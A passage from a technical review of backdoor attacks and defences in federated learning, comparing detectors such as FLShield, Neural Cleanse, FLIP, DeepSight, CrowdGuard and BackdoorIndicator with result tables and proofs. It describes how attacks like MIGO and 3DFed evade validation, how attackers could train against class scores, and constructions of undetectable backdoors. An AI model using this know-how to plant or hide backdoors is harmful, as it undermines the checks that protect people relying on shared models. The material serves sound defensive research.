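$$I_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\left[L(w;x,y) - L(w';x,y)\right]$$

where $D_k$ is the validator's data for that class. A positive value means that the candidate is an improvement. Because the server ranks candidates by their worst class, gains elsewhere can't offset damage to one class. Suppose a candidate lowers the loss by 0.02 on nine classes and raises it by 0.10 on cars. Its mean impact over the ten classes is $+0.008$, so an average would count it as a slight improvement. Its lowest value is $-0.10$, which would put it near the bottom of the ranking.

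The table gives attack success against the versions of FLShield that group or blend updates, from Kabir and colleagues' tests, again with 40% of clients malicious. The last column shows the results when they removed every malicious update by hand.

| Attack | No defence | Grouped | Blended | Attackers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split pixel pattern, CIFAR-10 | 66.27% | 1.73% | 1.69% | 2.75% |
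| Split pixel pattern, Fashion-MNIST | 56.15% | 3.25% | 5.13% | 3.03% |
| Green cars as birds, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All cars as trucks, CIFAR-10 | 42.08% | 5.27% | 6.14% | 4.46% |

FLShield stopped even the pixel pattern, which clean images don't contain, probably because of the attackers' weaker main-task performance described earlier.

When Kabir and colleagues replaced loss with accuracy per class in the test on relabelled cars, 26% of malicious candidates got through instead of none, and the final model recognised only 25% of cars instead of 89%. Against the split pixel pattern, accuracy per class could not separate malicious candidates from honest ones. Loss can rise as a model becomes less confident about a class, even before it makes more errors. BaFFLe counts errors, so it may miss such changes.

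Ranking by the worst class also helped. The model recognised 84% of cars with this ranking, and 73% when the server used the mean over classes instead. Separating the classes made validators agree more closely. When each validator had a dominant class that made up half of its data, reports from validators with different dominant classes were about as similar as reports from validators with the same one. A single average over all of a validator's data would have depended heavily on its mix of classes.

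Class-by-class scoring was not enough on its own, however. The defence failed when validators tested clients' updates directly, without grouping or blending, but it flagged every malicious update when three-quarters of each blended candidate came from similar updates. Kabir and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow data behind each client's model, which makes the model generalise poorly until other updates are mixed in. Adding per-class loss to ordinary validation scoring of raw updates might therefore help very little.

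### FLShield against stealthier attacks

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) tested FLShield against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In each of 300 rounds, three of the ten clients were malicious. The paper introduces one of the attacks, MIGO, which starts late in training and builds the backdoor from many small updates. The attacker lets its model move fairly freely during local training. Before submitting the model, the attacker pulls it back towards the global model, to a distance estimated from the global model's recent changes.

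Another attack, 3DFed, keeps malicious models close to the global model and adds different noise to each, so they don't resemble one another. The table shows the highest success each attack reached against FLShield.

| Attack | Dogs as trucks | Southwest planes as trucks | Dogs as cats, with no dogs in honest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.2% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Model replacement | 0.6% | 4.6% | 87.1% |
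| Neurotoxin | 1.0% | 96.9% | 83.0% |
| 3DFed | 80.2% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| MIGO | 81.8% | 98.5% | 93.2% |

FLShield stopped three of the five attempts to relabel all dogs but only one of the five edge-case attacks. Neves attributes the difference to per-class loss. Relabelling dogs sharply raises the loss on a class that every validator can check, so FLShield discarded the group containing the attackers. Relabelling Southwest planes barely affects the loss on planes in general. When the PGD attackers planted that backdoor, FLShield still put them in one group, but the group scored well enough for the server to accept it in more than half of the rounds.

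The third column is less informative because an honest model that was never trained on dogs may well classify one as a cat. In several tests of this kind, the success rate was already above 60% when the attack began.

The edge-case results are very different from the success rates under 10% that Kabir and colleagues reported. Neves tuned each attack's settings, and the attackers were active in every round. The share of backdoor images may matter too. Kabir and colleagues estimated that a working backdoor needs at least about eight backdoor images in a batch of 64, or 12.5%, but that estimate came from the split pixel pattern. MIGO succeeded against FLShield with natural triggers over 300 rounds, using 50 to 80 backdoor images with about 300 correctly labelled ones, a share of 14% to 21%.

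The test may have been somewhat unfair to FLShield. Neves describes the version that groups updates, which Kabir and colleagues recommend for large systems because small rounds are more likely to mix honest and malicious updates in one group. But Kabir and colleagues also used ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, and the grouped version did well there. FLShield also performed poorly in *FedSurrogate*. Together, these tests suggest that its original results don't carry over reliably to other attacks.

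The edge-case backdoors also lasted. MIGO's edge-case backdoor still worked on 84% of the test images 600 rounds after the attack ended. Its backdoor on dogs had disappeared by then, because honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled dog images to repair the model with.

### How far class scores rescue validation

These results show that clean validation data can reveal some backdoors. A server can expect to notice one that relabels a whole class, provided the server has examples of that class and the attacker doesn't hide as well as 3DFed or MIGO. It also has a reasonable chance of catching a sudden model replacement, or attackers who have given up too much main-task training to make room for the backdoor. Class scores can reveal backdoors that would change overall accuracy too little to notice.

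Class-by-class error scores help much less when the trigger is rare within its class and the attacker adds the backdoor gradually. BaFFLe compares each model with recently accepted ones, so a backdoor that grows a little each round could already be present in the models used for comparison. Nobody seems to have tested BaFFLe against MIGO, and BaFFLe's published successes on CIFAR-10 are against single scaled updates, which are about as abrupt as an attack can be.

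An attacker could also train against the class scores directly, by using the largest rise in loss on any one class as the anomaly term in the constrain-and-scale objective described earlier. This would require clean examples of every class, but not the server's own images. The attacker would have to keep ten losses steady instead of one, but splitting the score by class does not prevent the attack from succeeding if the trigger is absent from all ten classes.

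## Probing updates for hidden triggers

Accuracy and class-by-class errors can both miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the validation data. A server can probe for the backdoor more directly. Some probes try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change to clean images that makes the model give one particular answer. Others feed the same inputs to several submitted models and compare more than whether their answers are correct.

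### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion tests for a backdoor by searching for the smallest change that makes a model assign any image to a given label. In a backdoored model, that change can be as small as a yellow square that makes the model classify any image as a bird. In a clean model, the same result usually takes a larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which popularised the method for finished models, runs this search for each label and checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others.

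The change has two parts. A pattern $\delta$ gives the new pixel values, and a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, controls how much of the pattern shows. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, write the stamped image as

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

For a target label $t$ and a model $M$, the search then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(M(x'), t) + \alpha\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

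over a set of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as more stamped images receive label $t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, and it keeps the mask small. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask and the pattern.

Repeating the search for every label gives one mask size per label. *Neural Cleanse* then calculates an anomaly index for each:

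$$A_t = \frac{\bigl|\,\lVert m_t \rVert_1 - \text{median}\,\bigr|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

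Suppose the ten masks for a CIFAR-10 model have sizes 9, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66 and 70. The median is 59 and the MAD is 4. The label whose mask has size 9 therefore has an index of $50/5.93$, or about 8.4, and no other label has an index above 1.9.

A threshold of 2 may be reasonable for a customer checking one model, but it is too low for a server checking every update. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of labels in a clean model would fall more than two standard deviations below the average. With ten labels, about 21% of clean models would have at least one suspicious label, so a round of ten honest clients would produce about two false alarms on average. A server could raise the threshold considerably and still catch the label in the example.

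Inversion also takes a lot of computation. If each search takes 1,000 steps, a ten-class model needs 10,000 forward and backward passes. For ten clients, the server would need 100,000 every round. Scoring one model on 1,000 validation images in batches of 64 takes 16 forward passes. A next-word model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 50,000 searches per update. The method would also have to change, because words can't be blended like pixels.

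These figures assume one search per label, using images from all the other classes. That search can miss a backdoor that works only on images of cars. Searching separately for each pair of original and target classes would cover this case, but ten classes make 90 such pairs, and the number grows with the square of the class count.

### Hardening honest clients with FLIP

In FLIP, honest clients search for triggers and use them to train the model instead of to reject updates. Each selected client searches the global model for triggers using its own images. It stamps the recovered triggers on those images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on stamped and ordinary images together. When the server averages the updates, the client's update makes the global model less responsive to those triggers, which counteracts the malicious updates.

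To save time, a client first looks for one pattern per label and uses the results to estimate which pairs of classes are worth searching separately. It stores these estimates for later rounds. FLIP can also refuse to classify an input when the global model's confidence is low, because hardening tends to reduce confidence on triggered inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with four malicious clients among the ten selected in each round. Clients had unbalanced data, and the attacks began after the global model had converged. Each malicious client took part in only one round of the single-shot attack, while malicious clients took part in every round of the continuous attack. FLIP refused low-confidence inputs only in the continuous tests.

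| Attack | Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | MNIST | 80.12% | 0.13% | 97.55% | 96.05% |
| Single-shot | Fashion-MNIST | 96.72% | 3.16% | 81.01% | 78.20% |
| Single-shot | CIFAR-10 | 80.46% | 7.83% | 77.52% | 73.41% |
| Continuous | MNIST | 100.00% | 1.93% | 98.71% | 96.62% |
| Continuous | Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 17.65% | 80.35% | 72.99% |
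| Continuous | CIFAR-10 | 84.73% | 22.90% | 77.83% | 71.28% |

FLIP weakened the backdoor in every test but reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 7.4 points. Against the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, seven of the nine other defences tested did better. FLIP's advantage was against the continuous attack, where eight of the nine left the CIFAR-10 backdoor with a success rate above 60%. The ninth, Krum, lowered the success rate to 18.79% but also lowered accuracy to 40.29%. The paper says that all the existing defences fail against the continuous attack, but in its own results Krum held the MNIST backdoor to a 0.14% success rate with 97.59% accuracy.

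FLIP also includes a theorem for a model with one linear layer and a federation of one honest and one malicious client. If the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel, the honest client's hardening cannot make triggered inputs fit the attacker's label better than they would without hardening. An honest client has no way to check whether the recovered trigger meets this condition.

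### Inversion on individual updates

A server with clean images could run the same search on each submitted model and reject suspicious ones. FLIP does not do this, and it assumes that the server has no data. Besides the extra computation, the server would face a problem that doesn't arise with a single finished model. If an earlier attack has already planted the backdoor in the global model, honest clients start training from a backdoored model and probably return one too. The search would then find a small mask in every submission.

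The server could allow for this by also running the search on the current global model and looking for updates that make a label's mask much smaller. This would work best against an attacker who submits a complete backdoor at once. An attacker who builds the backdoor over many rounds can submit a model on which the trigger works for only some images. The search looks for a pattern that works on nearly all images, so it may then need a mask of ordinary size.

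Searching only the aggregated model would cut computation by a factor of ten in a round of ten clients and would work with secure aggregation. The server couldn't tell which client planted the trigger, but it could discard the round, as BaFFLe does, or train the model to ignore the trigger.

### Why small patches are easier to recover

A 3×3-pixel patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a search that recovers it exactly ends with a mask of size 9. Because the patch is in the same place in every image and has the same effect on all of them, a fixed mask and pattern can represent it perfectly. The penalty on mask size favours the patch over other ways of reaching the target label.

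Green paint on a car is much harder to represent. The mask would have to follow the car's outline, which differs from one photograph to the next. The search might still get the label "bird" by colouring most of the image green or by drawing something that looks like a bird, but a mask that large might also work on a clean model. The backdoor also applies only to cars, so a pattern that makes the model label dogs and ships as birds too would have to work for some other reason.

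An edge-case backdoor is even harder to find because its triggers are rare natural inputs that need no alteration. To activate the Southwest backdoor from an ordinary photograph of a dog, the search would have to draw an airliner over most of the picture. Drawing a truck would produce the same label, even in a clean model.

*DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection to ABS, a scanner that changes one neuron's output at a time and checks for a large change in the model's answer. ABS works for patches if training has made one neuron detect the patch and override the others, which is plausible when the training data contain the same image with and without the patch. With a semantic trigger, the whole input may matter, so a single neuron is less likely to be responsible.

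FLIP's published tests use only patches. Zhang and colleagues leave more complex triggers, such as reflections and combinations of objects, to future work.

### DeepSight's random inputs

DeepSight needs no images at all. The server generates 20,000 random inputs, feeds them to the global model and to each client's model, and compares the probabilities that the models give to each label. For label $i$ and client $k$, it calculates

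$$D_{k,i} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{s}\frac{f_i(s;\,w_k)}{f_i(s;\,w)}$$

where $f_i$ is the probability of label $i$, $w_k$ is the client's model and $w$ is the global model. The predictions on random noise are meaningless in themselves, but training on many examples with one label tends to make that label more likely for every input. If an attacker fills much of its data with cars labelled "bird", the ratio for "bird" may rise even though no input contains a car.

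The ratio for "bird" can also rise for an honest client with many pictures of birds, so DeepSight uses the ratios to group clients with similar training data, not to identify attackers directly. It combines them with two other comparisons, both based on changes to the model's last layer.

DeepSight uses a separate test to estimate how narrow each client's training data were. Each label has its own weights in the last layer, and these usually change more for labels that occur often. For each client, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes for each label, squares the totals and counts those that exceed a small fraction of the largest. It marks a client as suspicious if its count is below half the median. The server discards a group if at least a third of its members are suspicious, then clips the remaining updates to the median length.

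The table gives results from several experiments by Rieger and colleagues. The last column shows how many malicious updates the filter removed before clipping.

| Task and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DeepSight | Malicious updates filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit word prediction, trigger sentence | 100% | 0% | All |
| Network intrusion detection, malware traffic | 100% | 0% | All |
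| MNIST, white rectangle | 96.3% | 0.3% | All |
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 100% | 0% | None |
| CIFAR-10, Southwest planes | 53.06% | 7.14% | Not reported |

The fourth result follows from the paper's other figures, though the paper does not state it. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and 80% of the accepted updates were honest, so the server must have accepted every client's update. Clipping alone stopped the striped-wall backdoor. It may also have stopped the edge-case backdoor, for which the paper gives only the final success rate. That rate was no higher than the 11.2% measured without an attack, but main-task accuracy was 80.54%, compared with 86.46% in the undefended model.

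Some of these attacks were not stealthy. Without a defence, the MNIST attack reduced the global model's accuracy from 95.7% to 58.9%, and the striped-wall attack reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 84.1%. A server that checked the aggregate on a few hundred clean images would have noticed the first drop immediately and probably the second.

The comparison on random inputs was much less reliable by itself. When the server treated clients outside the main group as malicious, the comparison caught anywhere from none to all of the malicious updates, depending on the setting. It caught none in the Reddit task, because honest users' models differed so much that the malicious models, which were similar to each other, looked like the main group. It also caught none in a network-traffic test where the attacker trained its model to imitate the honest clients' output ratios. The full system caught all the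 attackers in both cases.

The share of poisoned data also affects detection. In one network-traffic experiment, the full filter missed every malicious update when 5% of the attackers' data was poisoned, and 6 out of 25 at 8% and 10%. Rieger and colleagues argue that attackers therefore face a dilemma, because a heavily trained backdoor is easy to filter and a weak one needs scaling, which clipping prevents. Clipping kept attack success at zero in these tests, but tests by Dao and colleagues showed that it is less dependable against attackers who send unscaled updates over many rounds.

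### Comparing hidden layers

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) argue in *CrowdGuard* that a backdoor must change how some neurons behave, even if it leaves the final answers unchanged. They therefore compare the outputs of every layer. The comparison uses ordinary images, so validators don't need an example of the trigger.

The server sends all the submitted models to each participating client, which runs them on its own images inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps even the machine's owner from reading the models. For each image and layer, the client measures the distance between each submitted model's output and the global model's. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own model, subtracts one, and squares the result, keeping the sign.

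Squaring exaggerates large differences. If the client's own model moved by 0.20 and another model moved by 0.21, the ratio is 1.05 and the final value is 0.0025. A model that moved by 0.26 has a ratio of 1.3 and a final value of 0.09, which is 36 times as large. CrowdGuard compares models using two distances, one sensitive to changes in direction and the other to changes in both direction and length. It averages the values separately for each label, because images of the same class pass through the network in similar ways.

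The client then reduces each model's values to a single number and uses statistical tests to check whether the models on one side of the median are spread differently from those on the other. If they are, it splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious and repeats the tests on the rest. The server then removes voting patterns that differ from the majority's and combines the remaining votes. Marking the smaller cluster and filtering the votes both rely on most clients being honest.

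Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard flagged every malicious update and no honest ones in a wide range of tests on CIFAR-10, MNIST and other data, including cases where each client held different classes. The paper considers pixel patterns, semantic triggers and relabelled classes. Checking 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds on a client's processor. The hardware requirement makes CrowdGuard better suited to a group of hospitals than to phones.

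A backdoor need not disturb the hidden layers on a given set of clean images, although one added through ordinary training plausibly would. The weight change in Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues preserves both the hidden outputs and the final outputs on a chosen set of clean points. An attacker who knows those points could apply it to an honestly trained model with a wide enough layer, and comparing hidden layers on those points would reveal only the effects of the honest training. CrowdGuard's validators, however, use private images, which the attacker could only approximate with its own.

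Other defences also use internal features. *EmInspector* (2024) inspects them in federated self-supervised learning, where clients train without labels. FLARE (2022), which targets model poisoning more generally, compares the penultimate-layer outputs of each pair of submitted models. It gives models whose outputs are far from the rest low trust scores and less weight in the average, so an honest client with unusual data may also lose influence.

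### Uncertainty on synthetic images

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL* (2026), give the server artificial images instead of real ones. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 14,523 pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes in exaggerated artistic styles. The server runs each client's model on these pictures and measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gives class $k$ a probability $P_k$, the entropy of the prediction is

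$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

The entropy is zero when the model assigns all probability to one class and about 2.3 when it assigns all ten classes equal probability. The client's score is its average entropy over the whole set.

The method relies on a side effect of training a model for both the main task and the backdoor. Alharbi and colleagues argue that the conflict between these tasks makes the model less certain about clean images. They chose stylised synthetic pictures to bring out the difference, although real CIFAR-10 images gave slightly better main-task accuracy. The synthetic pictures contain no triggers, so an attacker who trained the model well on both tasks could leave the score unchanged. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an answer is right, so a model that confidently classified every Southwest plane as a truck would have low entropy on those planes.

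The server accepts only clients whose scores fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The paper reports that in tests with 30 clients, 40% of them malicious, this rule caught all of the attackers. It also wrongly rejected 17% of honest clients when their data were moderately unbalanced and 20% when the data were more unbalanced. The attacks in its backdoor experiments were A3FL and two others with optimised triggers, and malicious clients poisoned half of their data.

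The reported false positive rate doesn't fit the rule of accepting only the middle 40% of clients. With 30 clients, that rule rejects 18. If those include all 12 attackers, they must also include 6 of the 18 honest clients, or 33%. In a round without attackers, all 18 rejected clients would be honest. The paper's theoretical guarantee allows this, since with these settings it only limits the rejection rate for honest clients to at most 60%.

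A wider band would keep more honest clients but catch fewer attackers. When the server accepted roughly the middle 75%, the reported detection rate fell to 75% with moderately unbalanced data and 56% with more unbalanced data. Entropy is therefore of some use in detecting these attacks, but the scores of honest and malicious clients overlap.

### Limits on searching for backdoors

A model may still contain a backdoor even when a probe finds nothing. The earlier hardness result by Wang and colleagues makes this precise for the worst case. Their Proposition 1 turns 3-SAT into the problem of deciding whether two networks give the same output on every input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

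The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its first layer computes $\max(2x_i - 1, 0)$, which is 1 when $x_i = 1$, and $\max(1 - 2x_i, 0)$, which is 1 when $x_i = 0$. These stand for the variable and its negation. For each clause, the network adds the three relevant values and caps the total at 1. If $c_j$ is the capped total for clause $j$ and there are $m$ clauses, the output is

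$$f(x) = \max(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m - m + 1,\; 0)$$

An assignment that satisfies every clause gives an output of 1. If it fails any clause, the sum is at most $m-1$ and the output is 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a positive output when the formula has no solution, because rounding each one to the nearest integer never lowers the output. The network therefore differs from one that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so an efficient method for comparing any two networks on every input would solve 3-SAT efficiently. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which makes the comparison NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either.

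Proposition 2 is about backdoors that random testing and gradient-based search would miss. It compares two very simple networks on inputs with $n$ values, each between 0 and 1. One always outputs zero on these inputs. The other outputs

$$g(x) = \max\left(\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n} - b,\; 0\right)$$

so it differs from zero only when the average of the inputs is above a threshold $b$. In their preprint, Wang and colleagues set $b = 1/2$ and state that the region where the average reaches this threshold has a volume of at most $e^{-n/2}$. The same threshold appears in the proof sketch and in the appendix, but it doesn't work. The average of $n$ uniformly random values is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, so the region fills half the cube.

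A threshold of 3/4 repairs the proof. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more:

$$P\left(\frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n} \ge \frac{1}{2} + t\right) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

With $t = 1/4$, the bound is $e^{-n/8}$. The networks still differ when every input is 1, where $g$ outputs 1/4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the region where the networks differ would have a volume of at most $e^{-384}$, or about $10^{-167}$. Random inputs would practically never land there. Outside that region, both networks output zero with zero gradient, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow.

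However, anyone who looked at this network's weights would find the backdoor at once, because it has only one neuron and a bright white image activates it. The result also assumes uniformly random pixels, but real photographs are not random, and many have an average pixel value above 3/4. Proposition 2 therefore shows that some backdoors escape tests of a network's outputs and gradients at random points, but not that they escape every inspection or that real data never activates them.

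Goldwasser and colleagues prove stronger results. Their signature-based backdoor, described earlier, requires that secure digital signatures exist and is hidden only from testers who query the model. Someone who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures, even if they couldn't forge one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the complete network and its training data. They apply to specific kinds of model with a randomly chosen first layer. A dishonest supplier follows the normal training algorithm but secretly tampers with its random choices. For models built on random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen waves before a linear classifier, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. A similar construction for simple ReLU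 networks assumes the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which here means finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

A malicious client has less freedom than that supplier because the server fixes the architecture. The server can also compare each submission with the model it sent out, and averaging with honest clients' updates may damage a delicate cryptographic mechanism. The proofs don't show whether an attacker could overcome these obstacles.

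The backdoors in the experiments above came from ordinary training, which often leaves traces such as an inflated target label or unusual hidden features. A probe that catches these traces can be useful, but it can't certify an update as clean, and a server that relies on them has to expect attackers to train them away. BackdoorIndicator plants the server's own task in the global model before clients train, so it doesn't have to search for the attacker's trigger.

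## Planting out-of-distribution tests in the global model

In a planted test, the server trains the global model on a small extra task using out-of-distribution images, sends the model out, and later checks how well each returned model still performs that task. In BackdoorIndicator, which requires no main-task data on the server, ordinary training should reduce a model's accuracy on the extra task, while training on a backdoor with the same target label should help preserve it.

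### Two backdoors with one target label

The idea comes from an experiment by Li and Dai (2024) in *BackdoorIndicator*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier centrally and gave it a backdoor that made it misclassify cars in front of a striped wall. They then stopped training on those cars and planted a second backdoor, triggered by a pixel pattern, with the same target label. The first backdoor kept working while they trained the second. When they continued training on clean images alone, the first backdoor soon disappeared.

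Li and Dai attribute this to the triggered images of both backdoors being out-of-distribution for the target class. If the target is "bird", each backdoor trains the model to classify pictures very unlike birds as birds, which clean images never do. They add in a footnote that the result may not hold for every pair of backdoors, and they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

BackdoorIndicator makes the server's task the first backdoor and treats any attack as the second:

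1. The server collects 800 out-of-distribution images and gives each a random main-task label. For CIFAR-10, Li and Dai used pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, so a lamp might get the label "frog".
2. At the start of each round, the server trains the global model on these images and sends the result to the selected clients.
3. The clients train on their own data and return their updates.
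4. The server measures each returned model's accuracy on the planted images, separately for each of the ten labels, and keeps the highest of the ten figures.
5. It rejects any model whose highest figure reaches 95% and averages the other updates.

In step 2, the server minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w') = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(w';\, D_o) + \lambda\,\lVert w' - w \rVert_2$$

where $D_o$ is the set of planted images, $w$ is the current global model and $w'$ is the model the server will send out. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the random labels. The second keeps $w'$ close to $w$ so that the model doesn't forget its main task, with $\lambda = 0.1$ by default.

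The server uses the highest per-label accuracy because it doesn't know the attacker's target label. Random labelling gives about 80 images per label, and a backdoor that targets "bird" should preserve the planted task only for the 80 images labelled "bird". If a malicious model got all of those right and a tenth of the rest, its overall accuracy on the planted task would be only 19%, but its accuracy for "bird" would be 100%. The server can also treat the label with the highest accuracy as the suspected target.

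The test takes little compute. Training on the planted images for 10 steps per round worked about as well as training for 200, and the server runs only 800 images through each returned model.

### Swapping the batch-normalisation statistics

The test works only if the server corrects for batch normalisation, a component of many image classifiers that keeps the numbers passing between layers on a similar scale. For a value $z$ in one channel of a layer, it computes

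$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

and then applies a learned scale and shift. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both and uses these after training, so that the answer for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

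The running averages describe the images the model has recently processed, so they change when a client trains on its own photographs. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on photographs, but both are 0.1 on the planted images. A value of 0.1 is normalized to 0 with the planted images' statistics and to −2 with the photographs'. Later layers that learned the planted task from values near 0 then receive −2, and the model may fail the task even though its weights still encode it.

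The server therefore stores two sets of statistics. It restores the main-task set before sending the model out. Before checking a returned model, it inserts the set it recorded while training on the planted images. In Li and Dai's two-backdoor experiment, the second backdoor barely seemed to help the first until they made this correction.

Restoring the main-task statistics also protects accuracy on the main task. When the planted images were handwritten characters from EMNIST, the global model scored 72.7% on CIFAR-10 without this step and 87.0% with it. With CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the main task's photographs, the difference was half a percentage point.

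### Detection rates on CIFAR-10

Li and Dai's main tests had 100 clients, with ten selected per round. They divided the images among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate uneven mixes of classes. They set its parameter to 0.2; smaller values make the mixes more uneven. One malicious client took part in every round for 250 rounds, starting at round 400, 800 or 1,200.

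The table gives a selection of the results. "Noise blend" is a trigger that mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole image.

| Backdoor and training method | First round of attack | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern, plain | 1,200 | 99.2% | 15.0% | 78.3% | 15.5% |
| Pixel pattern, PGD | 1,200 | 94.0% | 18.9% | 71.7% | 12.3% |
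| Edge case, plain | 1,200 | 73.2% | 23.3% | 49.4% | 12.1% |
| Noise blend, Neurotoxin | 800 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 85.3% | 34.2% |
| Striped wall, Chameleon | 1,200 | 64.0% | 21.2% | 58.7% | 6.2% |
| Striped wall, Chameleon | 400 | 16.8% | 24.6% | 20.6% | 19.6% |

BackdoorIndicator caught far more malicious updates than expected from the clean-data argument in the earlier sections, including most of the edge-case ones. Edge-case backdoors were still harder to detect than pixel patterns. This may be because a photo of a Southwest plane is fairly ordinary, so learning to label it a truck has less effect on how the model classifies out-of-distribution images.

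In the last row, the server flagged honest updates more often than malicious ones. The backdoor was weak with or without the defence, as early backdoors often are.

At these false positive rates, the server loses one or two of the nine honest updates in each round, which can help an attacker whose update is accepted. Li and Dai also tested FLAME, a defence that looks for updates pointing in unusual directions. Against the plain pixel attack, it flagged 1.6% of malicious updates and 44% of honest ones, and attack success rose from 78.3% to 88.1%. Discarding four of the nine honest updates raises the malicious update's share of the average from a tenth to a sixth.

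A high detection rate does not guarantee a harmless global model either. In a test with more evenly distributed data and a higher learning rate for the attacker, BackdoorIndicator flagged 89.6% of the 250 malicious updates. It missed about 26, and the backdoor still succeeded 56.2% of the time.

### Confident answers on unfamiliar images

Honest clients fail this test largely because neural networks tend to make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign one of ten labels to a handwritten letter, and it may assign the same label to nearly all letters. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that this bias makes BackdoorIndicator unreliable.

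An honest client might return a model that classifies almost every unfamiliar image as a ship. This model has forgotten the planted task, but it gets nearly all the planted images labelled "ship" right, so the server rejects it. Taking the highest of ten figures makes the problem worse, because a strong bias towards any label is enough for rejection.

Li and colleagues looked for this bias on CIFAR-10, using EMNIST characters as the unfamiliar images. Even when the server planted nothing, some honest models approached or exceeded the 95% threshold on one label. Planting made this more common. It also made the label a client's model favoured change from round to round. They attribute this change to the random labels, because two similar letters can get different labels, so the model learns an inconsistent rule and becomes less predictable on letters in general.

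In their tests, BackdoorIndicator flagged 23% to 31% of honest updates on CIFAR-10, 44% to 48% on CIFAR-100 and 46% to 58% on EMNIST. Li and Dai had reported only about 16% for a plain pixel attack on CIFAR-100, so the false-positive rate depends on the setting. Dao and colleagues similarly found that leading defences could fail under realistic client participation and adaptive triggers.

### Coward's reversed test

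Coward treats forgetting as the suspicious sign. It relies on another experiment with two backdoors, this time with different target labels. Li and colleagues first planted WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image, with class 1 as its target, and then planted a pixel pattern that targeted class 0. The WaNet backdoor weakened much faster than it did under ordinary training.

The server's planted task, which they call a watermark, has two parts. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server takes 1,000 EMNIST images and gives each kind of character one fixed label, so that every handwritten 0 is an "airplane". It then adds a trigger, WaNet by default, to a fifth of the images and labels all of these "ship", which is class 8. The training objective is

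$$\mathcal{L}(w') = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(w') + \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}(w') + \lambda\,\lVert w' - w \rVert_2$$

The first term is the loss on the plain characters and the second is the loss on the triggered ones. The first term uses fixed labels to avoid the disorder that random labels cause.

When the clients return their models, the server swaps the batch-normalisation statistics and measures the share of triggered characters that each model still classifies as ships. It rejects any model below 5%, a threshold lenient enough that an honest client's model can lose nine-tenths of the watermark and still pass. A model that classifies every unfamiliar image as a ship also passes, so that bias no longer hurts honest clients. A strong bias towards another label could still cause a false alarm, but in Li and colleagues' examples, triggered characters usually still received the trigger's label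 even when the model's predictions on plain characters had drifted.

The next table compares the two methods against a plain attack when clients' data were very uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates that were flagged, followed by the share of honest updates that were flagged.

| Main task | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% / 31.0% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
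| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% / 43.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 96.0% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

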